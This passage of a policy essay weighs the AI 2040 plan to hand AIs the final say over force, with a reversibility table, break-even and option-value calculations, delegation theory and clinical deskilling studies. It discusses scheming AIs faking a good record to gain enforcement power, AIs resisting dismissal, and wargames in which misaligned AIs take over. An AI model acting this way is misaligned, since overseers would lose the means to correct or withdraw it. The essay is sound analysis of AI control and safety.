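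*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical blog post, calls this half a deal and asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The post argues that agreements are useful because they give the weaker party something better than a shouting match, as the World Trade Organization's procedures are meant to do in trade. Governments might refuse to put their economies at a rival's mercy unless they knew how they would settle ordinary disputes. They would also need to recognise a violation. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether a new training method was dangerous.

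One of the scenario's authors replied for the AI Futures Project that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. He thought inspection and the threat of destruction would be a significant improvement even if governments had to improvise a way through each dispute. That may be true of the 2030s, but it is less reassuring for 2040, when the AIs would need agreed rules to enforce. If the governments had never agreed on a procedure, either the AIs would have to invent one or the stronger country would write it.

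The same critic fears surveillance, because inspectors would attach equipment to data centres that could give governments access to nearly everything people ask an AI. The plan allows some computing that keeps no record of users' questions, but it caps the fully private share at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide. Computing without that protection could reach the equivalent of a hundred billion, at which point about one chip in a million would be fully private. People would also be unable to run new advanced models on their own machines, because the plan bans their release.

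The author who replied offered to drop that ban and make far more of the computing private, and said the plan would still work. He accepted that governments might start with the published plan and slide into a more authoritarian version. But he thought every alternative except a complete shutdown had the same weakness. In their response to Krier, the authors add that the American government can already see inside data centres if it wants to, and that the plan would let the public see how companies train their models.

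Publishing training methods would help people notice if a company or a president had given AIs a hidden loyalty, but it would not protect an official whose private questions to an AI revealed her plan to withdraw from the agreement.

### Could anyone certify that the AIs are aligned?

The handover depends on people being right about the AIs before they give up the power to correct them. Krier, who has worked on AI policy for the British government, rejects the idea that researchers can solve alignment "once and for all, in 2037". He expects society to keep finding and fixing problems by trial and error.

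In reply, "AI 2040: Plan A" says its plan gives people ten more years for trial and error, compared with perhaps a few months on other paths. This is a good defence of the decade of research, but it doesn't answer the objection to the last step, after which a serious error might be impossible to fix.

Alexander describes a best case in which researchers replace today's AIs with a more mathematical kind and prove that it is aligned, or at least corrigible. Such a proof would be far better evidence than good behaviour, which a scheming AI can fake. But it would show only that the system meets a written definition. If the definition of a lawful order doesn't cover disputed elections, an AI could meet it and still defend the wrong government.

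The AIs would also have successors. Alexander notes that a method good enough for AIs at the level of top humans may not be good enough for superintelligence, so the AIs controlling the missiles would have to solve a harder problem than the one whose solution people had certified. If they made a mistake, humans could no longer overrule them.

Kokotajlo shares much of this worry. He says his team's "number one concern" is that regulators will approve something dangerous, and he thinks any attempt to build superintelligence carries this risk. He says anyone who finds the risk unacceptable should support a shutdown instead.

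### Keeping policy without the final say over force

Alexander writes that fully aligned AIs would "continue to let humans run the policy layer". This arrangement would last only as long as the AIs allowed it, because humans would have no way to enforce it.

That alone does not make it hopeless. Voters in a democracy have no army of their own either, and they rely on soldiers not to overthrow the government even though they could. But soldiers retire, and new recruits bring the attitudes of the society they grew up in. The AIs would hold the same power, and their designers would have tried to make their values permanent.

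The two layers are also hard to separate. Suppose two candidates each claim to have won an election, and both order the AIs to protect them. The AIs have to decide whose order is lawful, and whoever they choose will set taxes and run the schools. A parliament's vote, even one on public spending, can also become a question about force if it would shut a data centre that the AIs run on or take the country out of the agreement they are guarding.

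Turkey's army posed a similar problem for much of the twentieth century. It left ordinary government to civilians but saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic, and it removed elected governments in 1960 and 1980. Politicians had to consider what the generals would tolerate even when the generals did nothing. An AI guardian could be far more restrained than the Turkish army and still influence policy if politicians had to guess where it would intervene.

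Giving the AIs only a veto would be safer. An AI that could refuse to launch missiles, but could not fire them or command anything else, would prevent the mad launch in Alexander's example. Humans could still remove it, perhaps through a procedure that took a year and needed the consent of several governments, so that no one could do it during a coup. But a veto over missiles would not stop a country from building a secret superintelligence. To guarantee the whole agreement, the AIs would need the power to find such a project and shut it down, and they could use the same power against people trying to remove them.

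### The odds the authors give

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which 80,000 Hours compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Overall, he expects that people will not solve these problems in time.

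In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, a member of the team estimated that the agreement had about a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously degrading before 2040. They put the chance that a secret project would reach top human level undetected by then at around 10%. Combining the first estimate with the odds of adoption gives a 2.5–10% chance that an agreement both begins and lasts in good condition until the planned handover of force.

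The team has also played about 100 games in which people take the parts of governments, companies and AIs. Around ten began with America and China willing to attempt Plan A, and these went much better on average than the others, though some still failed. In roughly two, the countries limited computing power for several years without making much progress on alignment, then a new American administration removed the limits and misaligned AIs took over. In another, the AIs were aligned, but the president used them to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi. The final handover is meant to stop leaders like him, but he seized power before it took place. The games are weak evidence about real governments, because the players were mostly exploring the team's own assumptions.

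Kokotajlo would change some of the plan now. He thinks America should regulate its own companies before asking China for a deal, for instance by making them use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He might also prefer a full shutdown if he became convinced that international agreements could last for decades. There would then be much less reason to give AIs the final say over force, because people could uphold the agreements themselves.

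## Comparing the cases: what can be taken back and what order follows

AI 2040 leaves force until last so that people can be almost certain of their AIs by then. How certain they need to be depends on whether they could take a function back if they turned out to be wrong, and the six cases differ widely on this.

| Case | Noticing the fault | Authority to withdraw | Means to compel withdrawal | Doing the work without the AI | What remains after withdrawal |
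|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-first plans | Possible while people can still follow the research | The developer's leaders, if they will give up lead time | Switching the AIs off, unless they also run the developer's security | An older model that people trust, and staff who can work with it | Successor models that may have inherited a fault |
| AI laboratories in 2026 | Quick for an escape, slow for a subtle error in the results | Staff and executives, but nobody outside | An off switch that the AI does not control | Untested, because other models kept working | Results that other agents have already used |
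| Defensive cybersecurity | Easy for an outage, hard for a hidden weakness | The network's owner | Separate accounts and offline recovery keys | Staff on call and simpler tools | Leaked lists of flaws, damage to other people's systems |
| Administration and government | The people affected often notice first | Ministers, parliaments and courts | Court orders, with police behind them | Trained officials and readable records | Wrongful debts, and harm that refunds cannot repair |
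| Armed force and policing | Perhaps only when someone gives an unlawful order | Legislatures and courts, if commanders obey | Other armed people or systems, if enough remain | Soldiers and police who still train | Deaths, and possibly a new ruler |
| AI 2040 | Inspections and published training methods | Both governments until the handover; afterwards the AIs judge which orders are lawful | Destroying chips before the handover, nothing reliable after it | Very hard once most people have stopped working | Published algorithms, and any mistake in the AIs' rules |

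For research, network defence and administration, the means of taking the function back from AI lie outside the function itself. Armed force is different because it is the last resort for taking back any of the four functions, including armed force itself.

The authority column looks more reassuring than it should. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI systems that support decisions in organisations, draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, which is all that Kokotajlo's child king has, while real authority goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative.

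Research rates poorly in the last column because faults can carry over into successor models. Designing successors should therefore come later in the order than running experiments, although plans often group both under "research".

### How confident people need to be

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much being able to withdraw an AI matters. A trustworthy AI yields a benefit of 1 per period for 20 periods, or 20 in total. An untrustworthy one causes a loss of 10 per period. If people withdraw it after one period, they lose 15, which includes 5 for the withdrawal itself. If they cannot withdraw it, they lose 200 over the 20 periods.

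Let p be people's confidence that the AI is trustworthy. Handing over breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

- If withdrawal is certain to work, 20p = 15(1 − p), so p = 15/35, or about 43%.
- If withdrawal is impossible, 20p = 200(1 − p), so p = 200/220, or about 91%.

Most real cases lie between these. If q is the chance that withdrawal works, the average loss from an untrustworthy AI is L = 15q + 200(1 − q), and the break-even confidence is L/(20 + L).

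| Chance that withdrawal works | Average cost of an untrustworthy AI | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 43% |
| 90% | 33.5 | 63% |
| 30% | 144.5 | 88% |
| 0% | 200 | 91% |

The first small doubt about whether the AI can be withdrawn matters most. When confidence in withdrawal falls from 100% to 90%, the threshold rises by 20 percentage points, but when confidence falls from 30% to zero, the threshold rises by only three. An organisation that has never practised removing its AI should therefore not treat "it would probably work" as good enough.

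Noticing problems late does similar damage. If people are certain to succeed in withdrawing the AI but take three periods to notice a problem, they lose 35 instead of 15, and the threshold rises to 64%. Australia took four years to decide to switch off Robodebt, although it could have done so in an afternoon.

The gap between reversible and irreversible handovers also widens over a longer time horizon. Over 200 periods instead of 20, the threshold falls to 7% if withdrawal is certain, because a good AI has more time to produce benefits that outweigh the risk. If withdrawal is impossible, the threshold stays at 91%, because a bad AI also has more time to do harm.

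### Why one handover changes the others

Suppose a government has handed research to an AI with 70% confidence, and withdrawal would work 90% of the time. The expected value is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 33.5, a gain of about 4. The government then hands over enforcement, and the chance that it could withdraw the research AI falls to 30%. The expected value of handing over research is now 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 144.5, a loss of about 29, even though the research itself hasn't changed.

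Handing over enforcement has therefore lost the government about 33 on research alone, more than it could have gained from research if everything had gone well. It would lose the same amount again on every other function in the same position. Testing the police AI on its own would not reveal this loss, however well the AI policed.

The drop would be much smaller if the government handed over only its missile defences.

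The calculation underestimates the risk from scheming AIs, because it assumes that an untrustworthy AI starts doing visible harm at once. A scheming AI could produce good research for years, raise everyone's confidence, and act only after it or its allies controlled enough force. The government would hand over enforcement because of a record that the AI had produced to gain that power. Leaving enforcement until last helps only if people use the time to find evidence that a scheming AI could not easily fake.

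### What waiting is worth

At 95% confidence, even an irrevocable handover passes the break-even test. It is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9.

But suppose people could learn the truth about the AI by waiting one period. They would hand over the function for the remaining 19 periods if the AI was trustworthy and keep it if not, which has an expected value of 0.95 × 19 = 18.05. That is 9.05 better than handing over immediately, so handing over immediately makes sense only if the expected loss from outside dangers during that period is more than about 9.

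Economists have called this effect option value, or quasi-option value, for half a century. Arrow and Fisher asked in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) when to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. Fisher restated the model with two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). An owner who preserves the land in the first period can still develop it in the second, after learning what each choice is worth.

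An owner who plans to use that knowledge can make the better choice in each possible future, so the expected value is E[max(preserve, develop)], where E means the average over those futures. An owner who ignores it makes whichever choice looks better on average today, so the expected value is max(E[preserve], E[develop]). The first value is never lower than the second, and the difference between them is the option value.

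In the AI example, people who will learn the truth expect 18.05 from the last 19 periods. People who will not learn it expect 0.95 × 19 − 0.05 × 190 = 8.55. The option value is the difference, 9.5, but waiting gives up an expected gain of 0.45 in the first period, which leaves the advantage of 9.05.

Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something from it. If people know no more about the AI after waiting, they will hand over anyway and be 0.45 worse off, even with no outside dangers. A test that caught half of all untrustworthy AIs, and never rejected a good one, would make waiting better by 4.3. If it caught only one in twenty, waiting would barely be worthwhile. A pause therefore mostly uses up time unless it includes a research programme that can tell a scheming AI from an honest one.

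According to the OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, option value arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If people can definitely withdraw the AI, handing over now at 95% confidence is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 15 = 18.25, slightly more than waiting to learn the truth. The handover then also serves as a low-risk test, provided the AI's faults show quickly. This is a good argument for moving early on easily reversible work such as finding software flaws.

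Waiting can also do permanent harm, for instance if a rival's misaligned AI escapes in the meantime. In his plan for Redwood Research, Greenblatt accepts that outside dangers might sometimes justify making AIs more capable than people can confidently align. He also notes that the first outside danger big enough to be catastrophic might come well after the handover. Developers will probably have to guess how much of their lead to use preparing the handover and how much to leave for the AIs.

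### Delegating one task and delegating everything

An AI can be good enough for one job and unsafe in another, but the calculation treats it as either trustworthy or not. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence on the job precise. Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, also works at Anthropic.

They prove, under some technical assumptions, that delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment. Suppose a woman is willing to let an agent decide for her in every possible situation. Then the agent must prefer one option to another whenever she would if she knew exactly what the agent believes and wants.

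The condition is strict because a single disagreement breaks it. If she would choose A in some situation where the agent would choose B, someone could construct a decision whose options differ only in that situation. She would lose by delegating that decision, and she would be delegating it if she delegated everything.

Delegating a limited set of decisions allows more disagreement. In one of the paper's examples, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Her adviser will say either 60% or 40%, but she thinks he is so underconfident that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't know yet. She should let the adviser decide whether to buy it, because at any price he will do at least as well as she would alone. But if the ticket costs 90 cents and she hears him say 60%, she would buy it and he would refuse.

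The proof assumes that both sides have consistent beliefs and always maximise expected value. Herrmann and colleagues concede that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks. They argue that if delegating everything is this hard with rational agents whose reasoning people understand, it will be harder with opaque ones.

An agent's reach, meaning the options it has and the decisions it will face, also matters. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, and each opens a box only if its contents are worth at least zero on average. Alice can reach three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. Bob can reach those and two more, worth 2.5 and 5. Alice makes an average of about 0.67 per box she can reach and Bob makes 1.9, so she would gain by delegating to him even if he kept a fee of 1.

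Giving an AI more reach can also give it much worse options. An AI that commands the police has to decide whether to obey if parliament dismisses it, whereas officials can normally switch off one that only assesses benefit claims. Handing over enforcement therefore creates decisions in which a slight disagreement about who the lawful government is could be ruinous, and moves a limited delegation much closer to a universal one.

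People can learn by experience which tasks an AI handles well. The extended version of *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) describes a person who repeatedly chooses whether to act or delegate and tracks the results. In preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm usually settled on the better choice. But this method becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because people may not survive a mistake to learn from it.

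All this favours starting with narrow, frequent tasks that people can still shut off, such as searching for software flaws, running experiments, and assessing claims that a human can reopen. Designing successor models and running whole departments should wait until people can recognise faults in that kind of work. Command over force should come last, if at all, because handing it over makes earlier mistakes harder to correct. Security tasks therefore fall into two groups, with defensive repairs near the start of the order and the power to compel people at the end.

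### Keeping the skill to take work back

AIs might return a function without anyone compelling them. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives several reasons:

- The AIs might conclude that the handover was a mistake, because people had overestimated the outside dangers or should have sought broader agreement first.
- They might finish a limited job, such as dealing with a rogue superintelligence, and return control before the next phase.
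- They might be unable to achieve their goals without becoming more capable, and unable to stay trustworthy if they did.
- They might be misaligned in general but still honest enough to admit it and step aside.

The last reason is the weakest, because it relies on an AI's values having failed in general but still holding where people most need them. None of the reasons replaces the ability to force the AIs to withdraw, since the AIs would still be deciding whether to do so.

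People would also need to have kept the skill to resume the work. The commenter who warned that this skill fades added that people hand over the most demanding decisions first, the ones that built their judgement.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly showed doctors performing worse without AI after they had become used to it. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), examined four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In late 2021, the clinics introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and they switched it on or off according to the date.

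The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI fell to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When the doctors used AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was no improvement on their rate before it was introduced.

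The study has serious limits. It did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something other than AI exposure may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. The analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not account for every difference between patients. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can affect how much they find.

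A Norwegian trial is more encouraging. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors did not get clearly better or worse either. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

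That would be good news for anyone planning to take work back. But these doctors had used AI for only months, and they still steered the camera and inspected the bowel themselves. Officials who let an AI assess every claim for ten years would have no such practice. The Polish result also suggests that some practice may not be enough, because doctors did nearly half of the examinations without AI after it was introduced. A ministry that holds regular days without AI should therefore also measure how well its staff do on those days.

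### Trust too early, decisions too late

In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Kokotajlo writes that the AI Futures Project expects most powerful actors to hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and to hand over decisions too late, keeping a "human in the loop" long after that person mostly slows things down. He describes a possible "worst of both worlds" period between the two handoffs. AIs would control their own data centres and be able to improve themselves, so they could take over if they tried, but people would still refuse to let them deal with problems they could solve much better and faster.

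If a hospital let an AI control its entire network but made an exhausted doctor approve every routine prescription, the AI could shut the hospital down and patients would still wait for their medicine.

Kokotajlo says the group is not confident about this forecast, and that such a period might make sense if the AIs resemble his honest chief executive, whose aims differ from the board's. Greenblatt comments that if the alternatives are worse, handing over trust could be right even with a serious chance that the AIs are scheming. He thinks a larger obstacle to handing over decisions may be that AIs are not wise enough, or not really trying, on work that people cannot check. Kokotajlo agrees that the alternatives might be worse but does not want people to treat such a gamble as reasonable.

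Under the illustrative numbers, handing over trust too early is a much worse mistake than handing it over too late. An irrevocable handover to an untrustworthy AI is a loss of 200, while making a trustworthy one wait for a period is a loss of 1, plus whatever harm outside dangers do in the meantime. A slow human approver is therefore worth the delay as long as that person can still stop the AI. In the period Kokotajlo describes, the approver has lost that power, so the approval step still causes delay but no longer protects people.
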